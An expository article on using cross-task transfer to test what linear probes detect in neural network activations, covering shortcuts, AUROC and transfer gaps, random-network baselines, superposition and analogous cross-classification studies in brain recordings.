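# Cross-task transfer as a test of what a probe reads inside a neural network

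## Probes, shortcuts and the reason for a second task

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity holds. Researchers have built probes for parts of speech, sentiment, the state of a board game and whether a statement is true. A probe that does well on its training data may still have picked up something other than the intended property. Researchers can test for this with cross-task transfer. They train the probe on one task, try it on a second task where the same property matters but the context differs, and compare its score with that of a probe trained directly on the second task.

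### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation and usually written h. In Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, each activation has 2,304 entries.

The running example comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which investigates whether language models represent truth and falsehood. Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true and one false sentence about each, using the same template. For example, "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" is labeled true and "The city of Baghdad is in China" is labeled false. They ran the sentences through Llama-2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, and recorded the activation at the punctuation mark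 ending each sentence, where their earlier experiments suggested the model gathers information about the whole statement. This gives one vector h per sentence, with a label of 1 for true and 0 for false.

A linear probe turns each vector into a single score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant that shifts the total. In logistic regression, the commonest way to train such a probe, a further formula converts the score into a probability that the statement is true:

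p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A score of zero gives a probability of one half. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average penalty, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a sentence's activation lies along it. Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler method, which takes the vector from the average false activation to the average true one as the direction. More flexible probes, which have layers of their own, can learn a task by themselves instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training probes on random labels that could only be memorised. Linear probes memorised far less than the more flexible ones.

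Training a probe does not change the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formally describes a method in which the original model is trained once and then only supplies representations. In a transfer test, too, the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher reads the same layer and changes only the task, so a lower score on the new task cannot come from a change in the network.

The obvious way to grade a probe is by its accuracy, the share of statements that land on the correct side of zero. Many studies instead report AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.7 and −0.2, and three false ones score 0.4, −0.9 and −1.5. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that false statements tend to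 score higher than true ones.

Accuracy and AUROC respond differently when scores shift. If a new dataset adds 3 to all six scores above, the probe labels every statement true and accuracy falls from 67% to 50%, while AUROC stays at 0.89 because the order has not changed. A probe can therefore rank statements equally well on a new task and still have an accuracy no better than chance.

### Why a held-out split is not enough

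Machine learning researchers usually test a model on data held back from training. Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and, when testing on that same dataset, used the remaining 20%. This shows whether a probe has merely memorised its training sentences, but not which property it has found.

A true sentence about which country a city is in pairs names that often appear in the same texts, such as Sevastopol and Ukraine. Baghdad and China appear together much less often. A probe might therefore read truth, the association between the names, or the probability of the sentence as text. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 assigns to a city sentence correlates with its truth at 0.85. Association and text probability are confounds here, meaning properties of the data that vary together with the label. A probe that relies on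 either has found a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label on this task but isn't the property of interest. Researchers hope instead to find a general internal variable, a quantity such as "this statement is false" that the network represents in the same way across many tasks.

Suppose that association agrees with truth in 98 of every 100 city sentences. A probe that reads only association will then score about 98% on both the training sentences and the held-out ones, because a random split gives both parts the same mixture. Collecting ten times as many sentences from the same template would not change this. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The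 network could succeed by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would also work on new images built in the same way. When the shapes were moved elsewhere, the network's performance dropped to the level of guessing, which showed that it had used location.

Careful dataset construction removes some confounds. Marks and Tegmark sampled the countries in their false sentences in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. But designers can only balance the cues they think of. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes probes meant to report the colour of the node labelled A in a diagram. On image patches that contained coloured nodes, the probes reached 100% accuracy by reporting the patch's colour, without detecting whether the patch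 showed node A.

A probe can rely on shortcuts even when the real property is easy to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, for a setting where the concept's own features suffice for 100% accuracy. A probe trained to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes still puts weight on correlated features if those features also separate the examples closest to the boundary.

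A two-entry example shows how a probe trained on one task can fail on another. Let one entry of the activation be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let a second entry record association in the same way. In the city data the two entries always agree, so true statements sit at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first entry leaves each point at distance 1 from the boundary. A probe that weighs both entries equally leaves each point at distance 1.41, so training that maximizes the margin selects it. Now take a task in which association runs the other way, with true statements at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). The equal-weight probe gives every statement a score of zero and cannot tell true from false, although the first entry still separates them as well as before.

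The worse probe can even have the higher held-out score. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model's own answers to trivia questions were correct. They trained one set on ordinary labels, correct or incorrect, so those probes could rely on cues such as the length of the answer. For the other set, they appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probes to detect whether that word was right. Each answer appeared equally often with the right word and the wrong one, so no feature of the question and answer alone could predict the label. The table gives AUROC for Gemma-2-2b on TriviaQA, the training dataset, and on two question sets that were not used in training.

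| Test data | Ordinary labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, held out | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The ordinary probes did better than the balanced ones on held-out TriviaQA in two of the three models, but the balanced probes did better in five of six comparisons on new datasets. This fits the idea that ordinary labels let a probe benefit from cues specific to TriviaQA, but it is not conclusive, because the two sets of probes also read activations at different tokens.

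### Three measurements and the transfer gap

The second task therefore needs to be one where the label keeps its meaning but the shortcut no longer predicts it. Changing the topic may not be enough. Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset of sentences that translate Spanish words, which looks very different from the one about cities. But truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 in that dataset, so a probe that reads probability would transfer easily between the two. Inserting "not" into the city sentences keeps the topic but changes the correlation to −0.63, which makes the test much harder.

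The task that supplies the training data is the source task, and the new one is the target task. With the city sentences as source and the Spanish ones as target, a transfer test calls for these measurements:

| Measurement | Probe trained on | Probe tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Source score | City sentences | Held-out city sentences |
| Zero-shot score | City sentences | Spanish sentences |
| Target-trained score | Some of the Spanish sentences | Held-out Spanish sentences |

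In zero-shot transfer, the probe is tested with the exact w and b learned on the source task, without using any target labels. Any use of target data to adjust the probe, from moving the threshold to refitting all the weights, is adaptation. Researchers can easily use target labels by accident when they choose a layer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of whether language models encode the direction of cause and effect, transferred probes were near chance up to layer 16 and did best at layer 24. Choosing a layer based on target scores like these already uses target labels. Bhandari and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing each layer on TriviaQA and keeping it for every other dataset.

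The target-trained score estimates how much a probe of the same kind could read on the target at all. The transfer gap is the distance that remains:

transfer gap = target-trained score − zero-shot score

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, probes trained on one benchmark of causal questions and tested on another reached accuracies of 0.844 and 0.913 on two kinds of item. Probes trained on the second benchmark reached 0.981 and 0.988. The gaps are about 0.14 and 0.075, so probes not trained on the second benchmark could still read most of what probes trained on it could.

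Many studies report a different quantity, the drop from the source score to the zero-shot score. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, explain how this can mislead. A model scores 90 on its source data and 75 on a new domain, a drop of 15 points. If a model trained on the new domain would reach 80, the transfer gap is only 5. If it would reach 70, the gap is −5, and the transferred model does better than the native one. In general,

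source drop = transfer gap + (source score − target-trained score)

and the term in brackets reflects how much harder the target is, which has nothing to do with transfer. Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 such shifts, in whole language models rather than probes, and found that a harder target often accounted for a large drop.

A drop in a probe's score can be mistaken for a breakdown in the network's representation when the input itself has become less informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small networks on a statistical task for which the information in the input can be calculated exactly. When the data changed, a probe's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best R² that any method could reach from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Relative to that limit, the probe did about as well as before.

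A small performance gap between transferred probes and those trained on the target task also needs careful interpretation. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports probes that predict, while a model is still reasoning, whether it will reach the right answer. Probes trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did nearly as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as probes trained on OlympiadBench itself. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes capture general properties instead of surface cues. That is plausible, but both datasets consist of mathematics problems, so a cue common to mathematical writing would transfer just as well.

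### Present, shared and used

Probing results bear on three separate questions, and a good score on one is often taken for an answer to another.

The target-trained probe tests whether the information is present in the activations. If it scores well on held-out data, the activations contain something that predicts the label. A low score is harder to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

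Transfer tests whether the network encodes information in the same way across tasks. A network can encode the same information in two tasks but do so differently. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, true statements separated from false ones in both sets, but in opposite directions. A probe that followed the first direction would rank the second set backwards, even though a probe trained on the second set would do well on it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated in the same direction.

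A probe's score can't show whether the network uses the information, since activations can carry information that later layers don't use. Testing this requires intervening on the network's computation. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that it treated them like true statements. They took directions found on the city sentences and tested them on the Spanish sentences. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference between the averages scored 0.77, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish sentences about equally well.

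## What successful and failed transfer can mean

The usual argument from transfer is that a probe that still works on a new task has probably found a general internal variable, because such a variable is available in many datasets while a shortcut belongs to one. For example, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes probes that identify which of five hidden concepts a fine-tuned language model carries. The probes were trained on data from some fine-tuning protocols and prompting conditions and tested on others. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, and the paper takes the probes' high accuracy in the new conditions as a sign that they do not merely exploit features peculiar to one condition.

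Successful transfer rules out cues that stop working when the condition changes, but not cues that all the conditions share. Failed transfer shows only that one probe, with one set of weights, does not work on the target. The network may still hold a general variable that another probe could read.

### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose each activation has two entries: g, a general variable for truth, and s, a shortcut such as how probable the sentence is as text. In the source task, true statements average +1 on g and +2 on s, while false ones average −1 and −2. Each entry has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

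When the noise is equal on both entries, the best linear probe weights each entry by the distance between its class averages. The distances are 2 and 4, so the weights are (1, 2):

score = g + 2s

True statements then score 5 on average and false ones −5. The noise in the score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The difference between the scores of a random true statement and a random false one is normal, with a mean D of 10 and a variance of 5 + 5 = 10, so

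AUROC = Φ(D / √10)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For the source task this gives Φ(3.16), or about 0.999. A probe that reads g alone would reach only 0.92, so using the shortcut improves the source score considerably. Even without such a gain a probe may use the shortcut, and Kumar and colleagues showed exactly when it does if the concept occupies a single entry: the probe uses the other features if and only if those features separate the classes among the examples nearest the boundary.

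The same probe can be tested on three targets. In the neutral target, s has the same average for both classes. In the reversed target, true statements average −2 on s and false ones average +2. In the shortcut-only target, s has the same class averages as in the source, but g has the same average for both classes, so the activations contain no truth variable. The noise stays the same, and only D changes.

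| Target | D | Zero-shot AUROC | Target-trained AUROC | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Reversed | −6 | 0.03 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| Shortcut-only | 8 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.003 |

On the neutral target, the probe still gives s twice the weight of g, although s now adds only noise. On the reversed target, it ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, although g still separates the classes as well as before. On the shortcut-only target, transfer looks perfect even though there is no general variable for the probe to find.

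Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a general version of this calculation. Let u be the vector from the target's average false activation to its average true one, σ the standard deviation of the noise along the probe's direction, and α the cosine of the angle between the source direction and u. If the threshold lies halfway between the target's class averages, the transferred probe has an error rate of about

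error = Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

A cosine of 1 means that both tasks separate the classes along the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions. The cosines in the example are 0.45 for the neutral target, −0.60 for the reversed one and 0.89 for the shortcut-only one. The shortcut-only target has the highest cosine even though it has no truth variable, so a high cosine can show that two tasks share something but not what they share.

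The cosine also makes sharing a matter of degree. For a simple linear network that sees objects of different shapes and colours, Yang and colleagues work out how closely the shape direction for red objects ends up matching the one for blue objects:

α = (1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂))

Here ν₁ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the network's inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and ν₂ is the same measure for the outputs it learns to produce. If both are 0.25, the cosine settles at 0.6. The cosine also levelled off well below 1 in a convolutional network trained on pictures of shapes. A network may therefore encode a property in partly the same way in two tasks, and a middling score such as 0.74 is as consistent with that as with a shortcut.

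### Why a probe fails to transfer

A low zero-shot score has at least five possible causes, and most of them call for a different follow-up measurement.

| Explanation | Typical pattern | Measurement that helps to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe relies on a shortcut | Target-trained score high, zero-shot score low or reversed | Balance the suspected cue in the source data and retrain; also transfer from target to source |
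| The network has a separate variable for each task | Target-trained score high, zero-shot AUROC near 0.5 | Transfer from target to source, which should also give about 0.5 |
| The scores have a different offset or scale | AUROC high, accuracy low | Recalibrate the scores on some target data |
| The labels mean different things | Errors cluster where the two definitions disagree | Relabel part of the target by the source's definition |
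| The target activations lack the information | Target-trained score near 0.5 | Try other layers and more flexible probes |

Testing transfer in the opposite direction takes little extra work and is often informative. A probe trained on the neutral target learns to read g alone. It scores 0.92 on both tasks, whereas the source-trained probe dropped to 0.74 on the target. This asymmetry points to a shortcut in the source. If the network instead stored truth about cities in one entry and truth about translations in another, both probes would score about 0.5 when transferred.

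The check does not help with the reversed target. A probe trained on that target has weights of (1, −2) and scores 0.03 on the source, so transfer fails equally in both directions. A network that really flipped its code for truth between tasks would give the same pattern. Either a reversed shortcut or a flipped code could explain the opposite directions that Marks and Tegmark saw for "larger than" and "smaller than". A third task can help distinguish the two if the suspected shortcut does not predict the labels in that task.

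Source data can also contain a direction that transfers even when ordinary training misses it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes a search over principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A source-trained probe restricted to 8 to 15 of them nearly matched a target-trained probe. The search used target labels, so this was adaptation, but the source examples were enough to train a good probe once the search had excluded the misleading directions. In the two-coordinate example, deleting s before training similarly raises the score on the neutral target from 0.74 to 0.92.

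Datasets often use the same word for labels they define differently, so the difference is easy to overlook. In one dataset, "true" may mean that a statement is correct about the world, and in another that it agrees with an accompanying passage. If the probe's score recovers when the researcher relabels the target data using the source's definition, the probe was reading the same property in both datasets.

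Missing information is harder to establish. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), whose work *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises, split a probe's average loss into three parts:

loss = uncertainty in the labels − information in the activations + the probe's own error

A low score for a probe trained on the target task can come from either of the last two terms. A more flexible probe reduces the error due to the probe itself, but its score has to be checked against a control such as Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

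### Why a probe transfers

A high zero-shot score could mean that the network uses the same variable in both tasks, as researchers hope. A confound shared by the two tasks would explain the score equally well, as in the shortcut-only target. The activations may also be so rich that a linear probe could read almost any property from them, even if the network had learned nothing about it.

Testing for a shared confound requires examples where the confound and the label disagree. In the two-coordinate example, true statements with improbable wording average (1, −2). The source-trained probe gives this average a score of −3 and classifies it as false, which shows that the probe relies on how probable the wording is. If the confound tracks the label in every target dataset, ten successful transfers provide little more evidence than one.

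Rich activations can let a probe succeed even on an untrained network, so a probe's score should be compared with its score on one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports results for probes on a trained language model and on 100 copies with random weights in the layers but the original token vectors at the input. On a task about spatial location, probes on the last layer of the random copies still explained about 38% of the variation. The trained model's score was higher, and far outside the range of scores from the random copies. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would have attributed its whole score to training, including the part due to information already present in its input. Likewise, a transferred probe should score higher than a probe transferred in the same way on an untrained copy.

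### How much a random network already allows

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, put the richness explanation in mathematical form. Imagine a layer that computes d random functions of its input and has had no training. If a property varies smoothly enough with the input, it equals a weighted average over all such random functions. A sample of d functions approximates that average, much as a poll approximates an election result, and the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. To read k properties with a total squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

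d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

where K limits the size of the random functions and R measures the complexity of the properties. A linear probe only has to find the right weights. With enough dimensions, high accuracy is thus possible in a network that has learned nothing about the property.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. Let z be the factors that generated an input, such as the positions of objects in a picture, rescaled to have variance 1 and no correlation with one another. A network with activations f is a linear world model of these factors, with residual level σ², if

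f = Wz + μ + r

Here W is a fixed matrix and μ is a fixed vector. The residual r is uncorrelated with the factors, and its variance is at most σ² times that of Wz. With σ² = 0.1, the factors account for at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the variance in the activations. A successful linear probe shows only that the activations contain the factors, not that the factors account for most of the variance, as they do in a linear world model with a small residual.

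They propose three diagnostics:

- For reverse predictivity, the researcher predicts the activations from the factors and records the share of variance explained. If two entries hold two factors and 98 others hold unrelated numbers of equal variance, a probe reads the factors perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 2%.
- For spectral concentration, the researcher takes the directions along which the activations vary most, as many as there are independent factors, and rescales them to equal variance. The diagnostic is the average share of each direction that is a linear function of the factors.
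- For out-of-distribution generalisation, the researcher trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another. This is a transfer test.

The first test of the diagnostics was a simulation with known factors. Two random numbers passed through 256 fixed cosine functions and then through a two-layer network. In untrained networks, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the layer had about 100 units. The table shows the results at 1,024 units, where R² is the share of variation explained and weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

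| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Ordinary probe scores cannot distinguish these trained and untrained networks. Reverse predictivity can, and transfer does so less well. In the transfer test, probes trained on pairs of numbers near the centre of the range were tested on pairs further out. Untrained networks scored lower than trained ones at small widths but came close at large widths, so a wide enough random network can pass this kind of test.

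For a more realistic case, they used DINOv3, an image model from Meta. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West, with the same layouts in both. Each scene had four people and two animals. They trained linear probes to predict the positions in one style and tested them on the other. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and true positions.

| DINOv3 weights | Same style | Other style |
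|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The change of style lowered both correlations by similar amounts, so the trained model kept its advantage of about 0.4. But part of the advantage within one style came from a fixed setting in the probes' training that worked badly for random weights. With a tuned setting, the within-style advantage shrank to 0.22, so the advantage grew when the style changed. The contrast was clearest for the animals, whose positions transferred at about 0.76 in the trained model and at zero or below with random weights. This is good evidence that training gave DINOv3 position directions that still partly work when the style changes.

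The experiment also shows that a difference in scale can hide partial transfer. Kutluozen and colleagues had subtracted each style's average from its activations, which already uses unlabelled target data. On DINOv3's summary vector for the whole image, the transferred predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other. Yet R² fell as low as −58.8, far worse than always predicting the average. Rescaling the predictions using half of the target scenes raised R² to 0.16 and 0.31.

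By the stricter standard, DINOv3 falls well short. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 on the summary vector, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

Kutluozen and colleagues call their diagnostics necessary but not sufficient. A linear world model with a small residual has to do well on all of them, so a low score on any of them rules out such a model. High scores don't prove there is one, because an untrained network that stays close to its input can also score high when the factors dominate the picture. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple single-object scenes, reverse predictivity was 0.67 for DINOv3 with random weights, 0.11 for the trained model and 0.84 for raw pixels. Transfer doesn't always separate trained from untrained networks either. For CLIP, an image model trained with captions, the average correlation across the two drawing styles was 0.34 with trained weights and 0.31 with random ones.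 For ResNet-50, an older image network, it was higher with random weights, at 0.46 against 0.27.

The two-coordinate example has the same weakness. Its shortcut-only target has no truth variable, but the label still accounts for 4 of the 6 units of variance in the activations. Reverse predictivity is therefore 0.67, and the probe transfers at 0.99.

A low score on reverse predictivity or spectral concentration doesn't rule out a general variable, because both measure how dominant a factor is. A language model's activations also carry grammar, topic and much else, so a truth variable could work identically in every task and still account for a tiny share of the variance. Only the transfer diagnostic bears directly on whether the network encodes the variable in the same way across tasks.

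### When concepts share dimensions

A linear probe can fail to transfer even when the network encodes the property the same way in both tasks. This can happen under superposition, where a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two ideas that researchers often treat as one. Concepts are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of concept directions a₁, a₂ and so on, each multiplied by that concept's strength z₁, z₂ and so on. They are linearly accessible if linear probes can recover those strengths. A probe with weights b returns

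b·h = z₁(b·a₁) + z₂(b·a₂) + z₃(b·a₃) + …

To read concept 1, the probe needs b·a₁ to be 1 and the other products to be close to zero. Any other active concept with a sizeable product interferes with the reading.

An example with three concepts in two dimensions shows the effect on transfer. The concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1. The label is whether z₁ exceeds 0.5. In the source task, concept 2 always appears with either concept 1 or concept 3. A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5 classifies every example correctly, and no other linear rule does. In the target task, concepts 1 and 3 appear together, so the probe returns z₁ − z₃. If z₁ is 0.9 and z₃ is 0.6, the score is 0.3, which falls below the threshold even though z₁ exceeds 0.5, so the probe gives the wrong label. If the strengths are independent and uniformly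 distributed, the probe is wrong on 37.5% of target inputs.

A target-trained probe with weights (1, −1) makes no mistakes. Concept 1 has the same direction in both tasks, and the whole transfer gap comes from the concepts that appear alongside it. A researcher who saw these scores might well conclude, wrongly, that the network has a separate variable for each task. Even a linear probe trained on both tasks together could not get every example right. Each activation fits only one answer, so a nonlinear method could do so by first identifying which two concepts are active.

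Whether real layers are this crowded is uncertain. Garg and colleagues proved that if k out of m concepts are active at once, the number of dimensions needed for a linear readout to work on every possible combination grows roughly with k². For nonlinear readout, a multiple of k log(m/k) is enough. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active, in which linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear readout about 920. A typical language model layer has 4,096.

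Those figures leave out constant factors, and the k² result concerns the worst combination. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a multiple of k log m dimensions is enough if linear readout only has to work with high probability on a given combination. But the multiple can be large. For the same million concepts, with an error tolerance of 0.5, a 1% chance of failure and no other noise, the paper's formula gives about 15,000 dimensions. That number is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the theory does not settle whether 4,096 is too few.

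Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on new combinations of concepts, using artificial activations with ten active concepts each. The label again depended only on whether concept 1 exceeded 0.5. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from one half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the other half during the test. The researchers compared the linear probe with sparse coding, which searches for a small set of concepts that could have produced each activation. With up to 500 concepts in total, the linear probe was right on about 83% of the new combinations. Sparse coding was right on about 92% when it had to learn the concept directions from data, and about 97% when given the true ones. The activations therefore contained information that the linear probe missed. With many more concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn the directions well and did worse than the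 linear probe.

Interference may not explain the whole shortfall. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that concept 1 always appeared with the same other concepts in training, so the probe could also have used those concepts as a shortcut. They could not repeat the test on a language model, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. On ordinary text classification with Gemma-2-2b, where the combinations were not deliberately new, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and the linear probe 95.6%.

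## Cross-task classifiers in brain recordings

Neuroscientists trained classifiers on one task and tested them on another years before anyone tried this with language models. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) named the method and reviewed its early results in *Multivariate cross-classification*. Most of the studies they cover use functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Each scan gives one number per voxel, and a classifier takes these numbers as input, much as a probe takes an activation.

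### Training on sight, testing on touch

Kaplan and colleagues explain the method with an example in which people either see or touch apples and bananas. Researchers train a classifier to distinguish the fruits using activity in a brain region during sight, then apply it unchanged to activity during touch. If it can still distinguish them, the researchers conclude that the region represents each fruit similarly whether it is seen or touched.

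A classifier that works within each of two conditions may still fail to transfer between them. Dinstein and colleagues (2008), whose work Kaplan and colleagues describe, scanned people who performed or watched the hand gestures of rock, paper, scissors. In one region of the parietal cortex, classifiers could identify the gesture within either condition but not across the two. The region might contain intermingled but separate groups of neurons for performing and watching. But Oosterhof and colleagues (2010) later found transfer between performed and observed actions in the same region, possibly because they chose their voxels better. The earlier study may therefore have failed to find transfer because of how it measured the region's activity.

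Kaplan and colleagues warn that the choice of voxels matters because the voxels that best separate the fruits by sight may not respond similarly to touch. They also warn about shared confounds. If apples attract more attention than bananas in both conditions, a classifier can succeed by detecting the difference in attention. They treat accuracy within a single sense as a "soft ceiling" for accuracy across senses, much like the score of a probe trained on the target task.

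They recommend reporting both directions of transfer, since researchers could otherwise pick the better one. In another study by Oosterhof's group, classifiers trained on imagined hand actions worked on real ones, but those trained on real actions failed on imagined ones. *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech* (2026) gives a linear account of how such asymmetries can arise. It treats brain activity as a sum of components:

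imagined speech = P
mimed speech = P + A
speech aloud = P + A + S

Spoken, mimed and imagined speech all involve planning. Spoken and mimed speech also produce activity tied to moving the mouth, and speaking aloud adds activity that the other two lack. A classifier trained on mimed speech can rely on the movement activity, which is missing from imagined speech. A classifier trained on imagined speech can learn only from the planning activity, so it also works on mimed speech unless the movement activity makes the planning activity harder to detect. The same reasoning could explain the result for hand actions, if imagining an action produces only part of the activity that performing it does.

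### Decodable but not general

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned this kind of test into a measure called cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), which is a classifier's accuracy on task conditions absent from its training data. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) describes how to calculate CCGP for k binary variables. The researcher holds all but one variable fixed, trains a classifier to predict the remaining one, and averages its accuracy over the other 2^(k−1) − 1 settings of the fixed variables.

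*Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023), for example, trained classifiers to tell high-value from low-value options that appeared on the left. Testing them on held-out trials from the left gave the ordinary held-out score, and testing them on trials from the right gave the cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP).

The two scores can differ completely even when there is no noise. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, illustrate this with berries that are red or blue and come in two shapes, say round and long. Suppose that four neurons each respond to exactly one combination:

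| Berry | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, round | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, round | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, long | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A classifier trained on all four kinds of berry can use the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), which give every red berry a score of 1 and every blue berry a score of −1. A classifier trained only on round berries learns (1, −1, 0, 0). It always classifies the colour of new round berries correctly, but it gives every long berry a score of zero, so its performance on those is at chance.

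A short calculation covers the cases in between. Let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and s be +1 for round and −1 for long. Suppose that one direction in the neural activity carries colour with strength a, so its value is a·c. A second direction carries a colour signal that flips with shape, with value m·c·s, and a third carries shape alone. Training on round berries gives the first two directions the weights a and m. The score for a long berry is then

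score = a(a·c) + m(−m·c) = c(a² − m²)

| a | m | Colour accuracy, trained on all four kinds | CCGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Colour is perfectly decodable in every row, but it generalises only when the stable signal is stronger than the one that flips. The third row is equivalent to having one neuron per combination. In the last row, the classifier gets every long berry wrong. Real recordings can show this pattern too. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) distinguishes transfer above chance, at chance and significantly below chance, and calls the last "inverted axis generalization".

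The flipping signal lets a linear classifier separate combinations, such as red round and blue long berries from the other two kinds. In the second row, a classifier can do this and still generalise. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar compromise in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, where classifiers for several variables generalised across conditions and a linear classifier could still read many other groupings.

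### Response errors in two tasks

*Classifying Response Correctness across Different Task Sets* (Plewan, Wascher and colleagues, 2016) examined whether the brain's response to a mistake looks the same in different tasks. Twenty people wore caps that recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG). In a flanker task, they pressed a button to match the direction of an arrow while ignoring distracting arrows above and below it. In a rotation task, they judged whether a rotated letter was mirrored.

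For each button press, the researchers averaged the voltages at electrodes near the top of the head over two time windows, 20–100 and 180–250 milliseconds after the press, which gave ten numbers. Each person had made more correct responses than errors, so the researchers randomly selected an equal number of each to make chance accuracy 50%. They trained classifiers separately for each person. The table is a transfer matrix showing the average accuracy of classifiers trained on each task and tested on both.

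| Trained on | Tested on flanker | Tested on rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Flanker | 86% | 67% |
| Rotation | 75% | 75% |

Classifiers trained on the rotation task scored 75% on the flanker task, compared with 67% for transfer in the other direction. This difference doesn't show that the rotation-trained classifiers transfer better, because errors are easier to detect in the flanker task. Compared with classifiers trained on the target task, the transferred classifiers scored 11 points lower on the flanker task and 8 points lower on the rotation task.

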